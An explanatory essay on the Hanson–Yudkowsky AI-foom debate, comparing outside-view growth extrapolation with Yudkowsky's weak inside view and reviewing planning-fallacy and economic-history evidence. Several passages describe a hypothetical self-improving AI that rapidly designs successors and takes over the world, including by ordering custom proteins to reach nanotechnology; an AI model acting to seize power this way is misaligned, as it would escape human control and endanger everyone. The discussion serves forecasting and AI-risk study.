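# The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate: Inside-View and Outside-View Forecasts of Machine Intelligence

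## The 2008 debate and the two ways of forecasting

In the AI-foom debate of late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial-intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. A good part of the argument was about method. Hanson forecast from the record of economic growth and innovation, while Yudkowsky forecast from a theory of what intelligence does and what should happen once an intelligence starts redesigning itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and their comments on each other's posts.

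Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but he said he relied most on research into economic growth for this topic. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as his brainchild and published the 2013 book. His subject there was "Friendly AI", by which he meant AI whose ultimate goals and final behaviour are benevolent, however powerful it becomes.

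The statistician Olle Häggström (2013) summarised Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, a review of the book. Hanson expected whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular human brain in enough detail that a computer model of it behaves as that brain does. Once one such model works, copies are cheap to make, and the labour market and the economy change very quickly. Yudkowsky gave more weight to an AI that people design from scratch and that turns out to be better than people at designing AIs. In this scenario, it soon designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, and within weeks or even hours one is smart enough to take over the world.

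When Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with this second idea, Yudkowsky replied that the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested the "intelligence explosion", the positive feedback of a smart mind making itself smarter, and that numerous AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson said he had not meant to call Yudkowsky the originator. He complained that earlier descriptions were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with what economists usually work out when they argue about growth, and he wanted to know the best presentation of the idea so that he could criticise it.

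"Foom" is the debate's word for the outcome of such a spiral. In a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement", published on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The increase would be local in that it stayed inside one AI and left everyone else far behind. That AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. An AI as clever as Einstein but without robot hands would not qualify. Yudkowsky thought the technology would probably include full molecular nanotechnology, or machinery engineered at the scale of molecules, which the AI might reach by ordering custom proteins over the Internet with a 72-hour turnaround.

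### From June 2008 to the 2013 book

Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun discussing the subject before the main series. Hanson posted "In Innovation, Meta is Max" on 15 June 2008 and "Outside View of the Singularity" on 20 June. The second post used past jumps in growth to estimate the next one. Yudkowsky's "The Outside View's Domain", dated 21 June, discusses where that kind of reasoning applies. When the two talked at a conference in Oxford, Hanson proposed that they check whether the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory fitted historical growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never considered that his theory ought to produce numbers.

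Hanson opened the main series on 12 November with "Fund UberTool?". He asked readers to imagine a company that uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to burst out only when it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. A few days later he explained the comparison with AI, asking why people should believe such a plan of a small team of AIs if nobody would believe it of a toolmaker. He and Yudkowsky replied to each other's posts through the rest of November and into December. Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts on brain emulation, and James Miller contributed one called "Billion Dollar Bots".

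In June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The transcript is in the book, which runs to about 730 pages and also includes a summary of the debate by Kaj Sotala and "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a long technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. Häggström thought the summary was fair but could not quite see why it was included. He recommended the report as a more rigorous and systematic version of Yudkowsky's case than the posts' relaxed style allowed. The book is mostly but not entirely chronological, so its order does not always show who answered whom. For instance, a post that Hanson wrote in February 2010 sits between two from December 2008.

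### The inside view and the outside view

Both men took these terms from psychology. *Backward planning*, a later journal paper, recounts that in 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer. Yudkowsky had defined the two views in a post about this research, *Planning Fallacy*. Someone who takes the inside view considers the particular features of the task and builds a scenario of how it will go. Someone who takes the outside view deliberately ignores those features and asks how long broadly similar projects took. The past projects that the forecaster counts as similar are the reference class.

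Much of the evidence comes from Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), they tested and found support for three hypotheses: people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's; they predict from their plans and neglect relevant past experience; and when they do look back, they explain past delays in ways that make the delays seem irrelevant to the present case. In 1995 work described in *Planning Fallacy*, the same researchers asked students for the dates by which they thought it 50%, 75% and 99% probable that they would finish a personal academic project. Only 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third.

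The experiment on Christmas shopping comes closer to isolating the cause. The researchers asked one group to describe in detail where, when and how they would shop, and asked another group only when they expected to be done. On average, the planners expected to finish more than a week before Christmas and the others four days before. Both groups finished an average of three days before, so detailed planning had made the forecasts more optimistic without making people finish earlier. Buehler and Griffin (2003), in *Planning, personality, and prediction*, examined the role of a focus on the future in optimistic predictions of time. Asking people to be realistic does not seem to help much either. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues found that subjects gave indistinguishable answers when asked for a realistic best guess and when asked for the best case.

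Yudkowsky's post also describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline. A student who based the forecast only on that answer would have been right. The post gives no reference for these figures, so the exact numbers of days may be unreliable.

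These findings carry over to machine intelligence less than one might hope. The 1994 paper found the bias in people's forecasts of their own work but not in their forecasts of others' work, and a forecast of AI is largely about what other people, and eventually machines, will do. The students could also consult their experience with earlier essays, while AI forecasters have no earlier machine intelligences to consult. Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for tasks broadly similar to a class of past projects. He doubted that it would work even for troubled projects on the scale of Denver International Airport, which opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget. A commenter under his post who had been reading the literature had the impression that students who predicted earlier dates tended to finish earlier. If that is right, the students' inside view carried information about who would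 finish first, even though nearly everyone was too optimistic.

Hanson and Yudkowsky extended the two terms from essays and shopping to the history of life and technology. Hanson took the outside view and treated the arrival of machine intelligence as one more in a short series of jumps in growth. Yudkowsky called his method the *weak* inside view because he claimed only loose, qualitative conclusions from his causal reasoning. Häggström described the contrast in older terms, saying that Hanson relied more on induction, finding a past trend and extending it, while Yudkowsky was more willing to combine mechanisms and deduce things nobody had yet seen. He thought this distinction was close to, and perhaps the same as, the one between the outside and inside views.

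### What they agreed on, and the size of the gap

On 18 November Hanson posted "Setting the Stage", a summary of where he thought he and Yudkowsky stood. In his account, they agreed on many points. Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and was well worth thinking about now. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Feasible routes included emulation and direct hand-coding, in which programmers write the mind themselves with a few big insights and many small ones. They also agreed that some people should be working on how to make such machines "friendly", and that it is better to ignore the many people who say silly things on the subject than to believe the opposite of what they say.

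Two more items on Hanson's list concern method. The first is that mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies. The second is that long-term historical trends only weakly suggest the future, a sizable concession from Hanson, who was about to argue from such trends. In the reply that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky disputed none of this and corrected only who had thought of the intelligence explosion first.

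Hanson then listed the disagreements. A modest one was about which route would succeed first. Hanson expected emulation and Yudkowsky expected hand-coding. Hanson thought reasonable trend projections put emulation two to six decades away. The largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1%, and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

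As odds, 1% is 1 to 99 and 10% is 1 to 9, so the two men were at least a factor of 11 apart. A factor of 11 is about three and a half bits of evidence, which is a real difference but much smaller than the one between a believer and an unbeliever. Both figures also cover only a narrow event. They exclude a rise that took several years, that several AIs shared, or that began with an emulated brain. Even a 1% chance of losing control of the world is worrying, which may be why Hanson could agree that some people should work on friendliness.

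The gap bothered Hanson and Yudkowsky more than one might expect from its size. Häggström notes that both knew Robert Aumann's theorem that if two ideal Bayesian reasoners start from the same prior probabilities, and their estimates of some event are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. They took this to mean that a lasting disagreement was a sign that at least one of them was being irrational, so they kept returning to how each of them reasoned. Häggström was not sure he agreed, because two people may start from different priors, and nobody has shown which prior is correct.

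### Arrival, speed and locality

People discussing the debate tend to conflate three questions: when machine intelligence will arrive, how fast growth will be afterward, and how local that growth will be, meaning how much of it a single AI or project will capture. The answer to one settles very little about the others. If an economy of emulated workers doubled every month and thousands of firms shared in it, growth would be fast but not local. Growth would be local but slow if one laboratory drew steadily ahead of all its rivals over thirty years.

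Hanson and Yudkowsky differed somewhat on when machine intelligence would arrive, mainly because they expected it to come by different routes. They were much closer on speed than their reputations suggest. Hanson's extrapolation from past growth gave a transition of a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. Even at the slow end of that range, output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Yudkowsky's timescale for a foom was faster still, at weeks or hours, but Hanson was also forecasting a radical departure from current growth.

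Hanson and Yudkowsky did disagree about locality. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who object to his scenario object to the "fast" part, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part. In a local takeoff, the rapid growth happens inside one AI or project, rather than across an economy as in a global takeoff. The labels come from Yudkowsky's response to "Friendliness Factors", Hanson's 16 November post listing what determines how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson should have called it "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

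Some factors on the list widen the winner's lead, as when earlier wins make later ones easier or quality depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones. Others narrow it, as when competitors can copy each other's work, share standards, or need one another's inputs. Hanson thought the balance had shifted over time toward smaller leads. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry brought much less inequality between winners and losers. He attributed this change mainly to information leaking more easily, and took it as a good sign for the next transition.

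After Hanson reworded one sentence, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list. He added several of his own, including what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He focused mostly on this and the cumulative advantage of earlier wins, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Douglas Engelbart had not. Engelbart was the computer pioneer, best known for the mouse, whose team in the 1960s built software tools to help it build better tools. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than a team of humans with good tools.

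## Hanson's outside view: extrapolating past changes in growth

Hanson's doubts about a local takeoff grew out of his wider growth forecast of June 2008. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a future "singularity", by which he meant an overwhelming break with earlier trends, took the inside view. He thought people forget how quickly errors accumulate in detailed reasoning, so he asked how much one could learn by looking only at earlier breaks.

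Hanson counted perhaps four past changes in growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each began a period of faster growth with little warning, and the growth rate then stayed roughly steady until the next change. He based his forecast of an economy that doubles every week to month on this record.

The post does not show the calculation. Most of the numbers are in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article Hanson wrote for the magazine IEEE Spectrum in the same month. The statistical work comes from his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), which fitted curves to two million years of estimated world output.

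### The growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which total human or economic capacity doubles at a roughly steady rate. To measure growth over most of history, Hanson used population, because better technology mostly produced more people rather than richer people. For the last century or two, he preferred world product, the market value of everything the world produces.

Hanson calculated the hunting era's doubling time from population growth. In the article, the population grows from about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago to about 4 million people when farming began. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which Hanson rounded to a quarter of a million. For farming he used world product estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, which double about every 900 years, and for industry he used a doubling time of 15 years.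 So farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by a further factor of about 60.

The paper also considers the growth of animal brains. Hanson combined two fossil trends, in the mass of the largest animal and in brain size relative to body size, and concluded that the largest brain had doubled about every 34 million years. He conceded that brain size is not directly comparable with world product, but included it because an economy of human-like creatures apparently could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a big enough brain.

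| Mode | Start, in the June post | Doubling time and speed-up, in the article | Doubling time and speed-up, in the paper's preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million years ago | not given | 34 million years |
| Humans (hunting) | about 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 224,000 years; about 150 times |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | 900 years; about 250 times | 909 years; about 250 times |
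| Industry | about 200 years ago | 15 years; about 60 times | 6.3 years; about 140 times |

The article and the paper disagree sharply only about industry, and the cause is the formula that joins one mode to the next. Hanson first tried a plain sum of four exponential curves. One of the four had a doubling time of 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, and he found it hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a plain sum. He then tried a formula from economics with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

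(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The number *a* sets how abrupt the change is. If *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If *a* is very large, the bigger mode takes over at once, and if *a* is close to 0, the change is very slow. The best fit gave 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which complemented farming more than it replaced it.

In this version the industrial mode on its own doubles every 6.3 years. The world economy has not grown that fast because it is still in the middle of a long transition, and the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020. Hanson preferred this model, which had slightly smaller errors than the four-curve sum and the same number of adjustable parameters.

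### Why the forecast is "a week to a month"

In the article, Hanson applies speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to the current doubling time of about 15 years, and concludes that the economy would soon double in a week to a month. But 15 years is about 5,480 days, so dividing by 250 gives 22 days, and dividing by 60 gives 91 days, or three months. The discrepancy is too large to be a rounding error, since an economy that doubles every 91 days grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 22 days grows about 100,000-fold.

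Readers cannot reproduce the article's headline range from the article alone, but the paper's preferred model explains most of the discrepancy. If the industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, repeating one of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, all within the published range. Dividing 6.3 years by the article's speed-up factors of 250 and 60 gives 9 and 38 days, which recovers the whole range. Hanson does not say he did this, and it would mix two models, because with a 6.3-year doubling time the last speed-up was a factor of about 140, not 60.

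Earlier versions of the forecast gave much wider ranges. In a June 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The four-curve sum has a similar spread because the 58-year curve adds two small speed-ups, of about 15-fold and 4-fold, to the list of precedents. The CES model removes them by treating the whole period as one slow transition, so most of the forecast's apparent precision comes from the choice of formula.

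Hanson usually stated the result cautiously. In the abstract for the December version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record only "weakly" suggests a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The magazine article opens with "I expect", which Hanson said on his blog was "a bit too boldly" put. In his last draft, he had written that the change "may" follow.

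The same figures also support a forecast of much slower growth. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* accepts the speed-ups of 250 and 60 but suggests they are shrinking by a factor of about four each time. The next speed-up would then be 15, and the economy would double once a year. The two ratios fit this pattern as well as they fit Hanson's, although the speed-ups shrink much less if industry really doubles every 6.3 years.

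### When the next transition is due

Hanson estimated the date separately from the speed. He assumed that growth modes last for similar numbers of doublings. By the article's count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so the next transition already seems overdue. Brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the transition would come around 2075, according to the article.

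This date has the same problem as the doubling time. Six more doublings at 15 years each, starting in 2008, would end in about 2098, but the paper's preferred model gives 2072 because its growth is still speeding up.

The timing of a new growth mode may depend more on the size of the economy than on the calendar, which is a reason to count doublings rather than years. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or people may get more chances to discover one as the economy grows. But the method's answer varies with the model, the precedent and the way of counting. The sample dates in the paper run from 1963 to 2162, and some had passed before Hanson wrote it.

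Hanson checked what his models would have predicted from data ending in 1900. His preferred model gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but it had industry overtaking farming in about 2060 instead of 2020. As a result, it forecast 22-fold growth for the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold. The four-curve sum, which he liked less, forecast 35-fold growth. He concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates.

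Hanson expected the transition itself to be quick. Farming took a few millennia to take over and industry a few centuries, in each case much less than the old doubling time. If the next change were as gradual as the industrial revolution in relative terms, he expected the economy to be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might then grow a million-fold in two more years.

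### What the forecast leaves open

The growth record alone can't show which technology would cause the next jump or when AI would arrive. In the article, Hanson considers the cause only after extrapolating, and he answers by elimination. Improving one small sector would not be enough. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of American output. Wages, by contrast, made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything.

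Hanson guessed that brain emulation was the best chance of getting such machines within a century. Someone could accept either that guess or his growth forecast without accepting the other. Machines about as capable as people would be enough for the argument, even if they didn't keep getting smarter, because factories could turn out workers faster than parents can raise them and the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows.

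Hanson had also used economic theory to estimate when growth would become much faster, and got a later date. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) modelled the supply of investment and the demand for it. In his model, growth becomes very fast as savings approach a threshold. He estimated that savings were at 13% of the threshold in 1750 and 68% in 1995, and that the world might reach it in about another century and a half. He doubted that any single technology could bring the date forward, because it would have to improve almost every form of capital at once. The essay is dated 1 June 1998, four days before he announced his growth-mode estimate of about 50 years.

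During the debate, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials did not continue. Hanson answered that it would be "only one or two bits of surprise", which means he gave that outcome a 25% to 50% chance. So he was a good deal less confident than "a week to a month" sounds. He also did not want people to treat this projection as his whole case. In a comment under *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, a later LessWrong post, he objected that his responses had consisted of "a lot more than just projecting a new growth jump".

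### The small number of precedents

Four transitions give only three speed-ups, because animal brains have no measured mode before them. The article's main calculation uses two. (Whether any of these events resembles a self-improving AI is a separate problem.)

Two ratios are almost no help in predicting a third. Even if past and future speed-ups are all random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an assumption about as favorable to Hanson as possible, the usual 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about half a second to about 800,000 years. Adding the brain-to-hunting ratio and using the paper's 6.3-year figure for industry narrows the interval to between three days and eight weeks.

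That is a huge improvement, but it depends on two doubtful inputs: the assumption that the size of the largest animal brain and the output of the world economy belong in the same series, and a doubling time that the world economy as a whole has not yet reached. The three ratios are also less independent than they look, since Hanson chose where each era begins by looking for places where growth changed. He acknowledged that accepting the model means saying that only a handful of the economy's thousands of large changes were fundamental.

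### The ancient data

The early figures for world product depend on an assumption about income, so they are not really measurements of output. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of the series that Hanson used, De Long explains that he combined estimates of population with "largely-Malthusian" estimates of income, which assume that income stayed close to subsistence for most of history.

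De Long thought his choice of population estimates hardly mattered, because nearly all of them agreed. The exception was around 5000 BC, where one source differed from the rest by a factor of about eight. This disagreement is awkward for Hanson because his preferred model has farming overtake hunting in 4856 BC.

The agreement elsewhere is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sources copy from each other. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1500 largely to a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economist Michael Kremer, whose population series De Long used, relied on the same atlas. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be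 a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Estimates for the hunting era are worse still. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people at 2 million BC and half a million at around 750,000 BC. A March 2000 mailing-list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quotes a fit from before this change. In that fit, the growth mode before farming had a doubling time of 130,000 years rather than 224,000, and a different, much slower mode came before it.

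DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course, puts the population at 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago, instead of two million years ago. If it grew from there to Hanson's 4 million by the start of farming, it doubled about every 7,500 years, and farming sped growth up by a factor of about 8 rather than 250. DeLong's date comes from one line in a course outline rather than a careful estimate, and the population may have crashed to that level and then recovered. Still, the factor of 250 depends heavily on when the population is assumed to have been 10,000.

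Hanson has answered part of this. In *Testing My Growth Model* he admits that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras is "pretty poor". He still proposes testing the model against the past, since it requires human capacity to have grown fairly smoothly through the forager era, "even if rare disasters temporarily disrupted the use of that capacity". A population crash would therefore not refute the model, but it would make population a bad measure of capacity, and population is the only measure his series has for that era.

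### Separate modes or one accelerating curve

Even with perfect data, one could describe the same history without separate growth modes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky says that the modern period is clearly the shortest and the fastest, and that either a new growth mode or continuous acceleration could explain this. He calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to work out the first possibility.

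The second is usually called hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth the growth rate stays the same as the economy gets bigger. Under hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. David Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's post, writes this as

growth rate = s × y^B,

where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer's population data suggested a *B* of 1, at which each doubling takes half as long as the last. Roodman's estimate for world product since 10,000 BC was about 0.55, at which each takes about 68% as long.

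Hyperbolic growth curves have a bad record when taken literally. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for his own data reached infinity in 2004. Later work usually allows for the recent slowdown in growth or moves the date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the date at 2052, give or take ten years.

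Hanson did compare the two descriptions, and found an average error of 10% for his hyperbola, 1.8% for the sum of exponentials, and 1.7% for the CES model. The difference is less decisive than it sounds because his models have eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. Paul Christiano made this objection in his reply to Garfinkel, and also argued that two sudden jumps are not a simpler explanation to begin with than continuous but noisy acceleration.

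Roodman's more basic complaint was that Hanson, like almost everyone else in this literature, never specified how random errors behave, and that without this nobody can say how much better one curve fits than another. The usual tests assume that errors are independent, but Hanson reports that his main errors came from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so when his curve is too high in one century, it is likely to be too high in the next.

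The best evidence for a single curve comes from recent centuries, which also have the best data. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using De Long's figures without their allowance for new kinds of goods. The doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. An economy that switched from a mode in which output doubled every 900 years to one in which it doubled every 15 should not spend centuries at the speeds in between.

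The CES model can reproduce this gradual change, but the transition then takes more than four centuries. With *a* at 0.094, the industrial mode's weight in the overall growth rate rises from 10% in about 1806 to 90% in about 2234. A transition that slow is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration. If the next transition arrives in the 2070s, it will also interrupt the industrial mode before that mode has reached its own steady growth rate.

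However, a world total can change slowly even if each region changes fast, because regions do not all change at once. Roodman found this plausible. His favourite part of Garfinkel's post was the radiocarbon evidence that farming, like industry, brought distinct accelerations in different places. His own hyperbolic model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820, and he accepted that growth may well come in episodes.

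Garfinkel, who set out to criticise the hyperbola rather than Hanson, found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend before the industrial revolution, and thought a one-off change was at least as consistent with the evidence. Christiano largely accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. But Garfinkel's view does not support Hanson's version either. He called the three exponentials the "neatest alternative", but thought it most likely that growth in each era was messy, with a rough upper limit on its speed. If he is right, hunting and farming have no steady doubling times, so there are no ratios to extrapolate.

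Both descriptions also fit poorly with the slowdown since about 1970. Christiano's last two doublings took 20 years and then more than 20, but on a hyperbola they would get shorter. In the CES model, the growth rate at the 2020 crossover should be halfway between the two modes' own rates, or about 5.5% a year. A reader of Christiano's post put actual growth at around 3.5%, down from about 6% in 1965. De Long's preferred series multiplies modern output by four to account for improvements in quality since 1800, but spread evenly over that period, this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year. The reader wondered whether growth had already peaked. Roodman points out in his essay for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and says it is impossible to be sure about this one.

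The choice between the curves matters less than the argument suggests, because they differ mainly in how much warning they give. Roodman notes that Hanson's series also ends in a singularity if extended, since the growth mode after next could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds. In Christiano's illustrative path, the economy takes ten years to double, then five, then two, then one, so about eight years pass between the end of the ten-year doubling and the end of the one-year doubling. Hanson expected annual doubling within three years of the first visible sign.

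## Yudkowsky's weak inside view: reasoning from causes without numbers

Yudkowsky distrusted both Hanson's growth modes and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's theory of steadily accelerating change because he thought each extended a trend past the point where its causes change. When he was younger, he had himself extrapolated Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power every year or two, to estimate when computers would match the hardware of the human brain. He gave this up once he realised that the hardware a mind needs depends on how clever its design is, so the date meant little for any AI that did not copy the brain's algorithms.

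In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) turned this distrust into a scheme for choosing a forecasting method. He admitted that he had to some extent produced this argument after reaching his conclusion, which is a reason to check it more carefully than usual.

### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky's "strong inside view" applies when a forecaster can predict each part of a system precisely and calculate how the whole will behave, even if nobody has seen anything like it. For example, engineers can plot the path of the first moon rocket before launching it, or verify a computer chip before it is manufactured.

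Other problems come from what he called "a barrel of causally similar problems", in which people are too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. Writing a textbook is a typical case. For these problems he recommended the outside view, which means expecting a result like the earlier ones and not adjusting it for reasons to think this time will be better.

That leaves "new things under the Sun", where the forces behind the earlier cases have themselves changed. He had in mind superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Nobody understands the parts well enough for an exact calculation, and he thought people who tried the outside view would only argue about which past cases were similar. For such problems he recommended the weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support is lopsided.

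Yudkowsky recommended imprecise causal reasoning because he thought the other two methods would fail. He did not think it was a good method in general. In a comment that June, he ranked it last of the three and called it "confusing and rationality-challenging".

### The test of changed causes

Hanson kept asking what Yudkowsky meant when he called some reasoning "deep" and other reasoning "surface". Yudkowsky answered that he suspects a generalization is surface reasoning when it carries "a level N feature across a shift in level N − 1 causes". Level N is the pattern, and level N − 1 is whatever produces it. For example, Moore's law is a pattern in the power of computers, and human engineers produce the computers.

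Kurzweil continued his graphs past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. That would be reasonable if Moore's law were a basic law of physics. But if its pace has something to do with how fast engineers think, there is no reason for it to stay the same once machines do the thinking. In 2008, Yudkowsky would not have bet against someone who extended the same line to 2015, since human engineers would still be doing the work.

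So the same curve can be a sound basis for one forecast and a surface generalization in another. Hanson similarly argued in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether a resemblance matters depends on one's purpose. A hammer may resemble a mask in texture and colour, which is irrelevant to the effort of carrying the hammer around but matters a lot to someone who wants to hang the hammer on a wall.

Yudkowsky then imagined replacing the human engineers with better-designed minds that run a million times faster, so that a year of thought takes about 32 seconds. He was willing to say of technological progress that "Things should speed up here", and said he would be "downright indignant" if such minds made slower progress than human engineers. But he declined to say how much faster progress would be, such as that a doubling time should fall by half, or even that it would still be exponential. He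 thought computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop forever.

One reader objected that computers already help design chips, and that each generation needs more of this help just to keep the doubling time from growing, because the easy improvements come first. The reader also pointed out that projects which had bet on faster or slower progress than Moore's law, such as Ted Nelson's Xanadu, had failed. Yudkowsky replied that minds running a million times faster than ours would do ten million years of thinking in ten years. If Moore's law continued at one doubling every 18 months, computers would be only about a hundred times faster after those ten years.

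The reader had a good explanation of why progress may not speed up in proportion to thought, but it doesn't show that ten million years of thought would achieve no more than ten years of human work. The failed projects are also weak evidence, because they expected progress to depart from the graph while people were still designing the chips, when Yudkowsky would have trusted the graph too.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore hard to deny, but Hanson never denied it, and his own forecast has growth speeding up by a factor of 60 or more. The Moore's law argument also assumes the fast minds exist, and it gives no reason to think that one project, rather than thousands, would own them. In his reply, Hanson asked for the missing analysis that led Yudkowsky to expect hand-coded AI within a few decades, in the form of a single machine suddenly able to take over the world.

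### Who decides that a case is new?

To use the scheme, someone has to judge that the causes have changed enough to rule out the outside view. Hanson had warned about such judgments in *Outside View of Singularity* in June 2008. He concluded from past transitions that the next one would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He told readers to expect "excuses why the next singularity is also an exception", and reminded them that people had said the old rules did not apply to dot-com companies.

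This annoyed Yudkowsky, who answered the next day with a parable, *The Outside View's Domain*. It reworks an argument from Plato's *Phaedo* that because sleeping and waking arise from each other, and life and death are opposites in the same way, the souls of the dead must exist in Hades. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato knows Kahneman's research. Whenever his opponent Phaecrinon says that death is not like sleep, Plato accuses him of pleading a special exception, like a software manager who claims to have better programmers.

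Phaecrinon points out that engineers succeed with detailed calculations. Plato replies that engineers have a record of success, so trusting them follows from the outside view itself. Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the rule has limits and wants to narrow its scope further. He says that someone who always finishes Christmas shopping a day early should not expect to finish a textbook a day before its deadline.

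Plato reasonably answers that we know textbooks run late because people have written many of them. The first textbook author could have argued that shoppers face crowds and traffic while an author controls the whole job, and so predicted an even earlier finish. If so, our sense of which differences matter may come from hindsight. Yudkowsky also gives Plato the last word. When Phaecrinon says that people who reason about causes can at least settle their disputes, Plato replies that they may be "coming to agreement on folly".

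Phaecrinon offers signs for telling the domains apart. Exact calculation works where people routinely predict results very precisely. The outside view works where people have done the same kind of task many times but predict the results imprecisely and usually too optimistically. In the remaining cases, people cannot agree about what is similar to what, and Phaecrinon concedes that perhaps neither view will help. By November, Yudkowsky was a little more hopeful and called the weak inside view the best we can do.

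Disagreement is a poor sign that the outside view has failed, because anyone who dislikes a comparison can create disagreement by disputing it. The test of changed causes does not solve the problem either, because the software manager passes it by having better programmers. The evidence against him is that earlier managers said the same thing and still finished late, which is an outside view of managers' excuses. Plato asks what would stop a manager from claiming that his project differs from all others as a cat differs from a human. Phaecrinon replies that such managers are "fools and nothing can be done about it", and offers no rule to stop them.

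In his reply, *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson was more modest than in his warning about excuses. He said he had never claimed that his outside view was the only or best one, or that it trumped every inside view. He thought the two methods were usually of roughly comparable value. He also argued that uncertainty hurts both, because an outside view requires choosing the cases, variables and statistical model, while an inside view requires choosing which few causes to include and how likely each parameter value is. So he saw no general rule that the inside view becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows.

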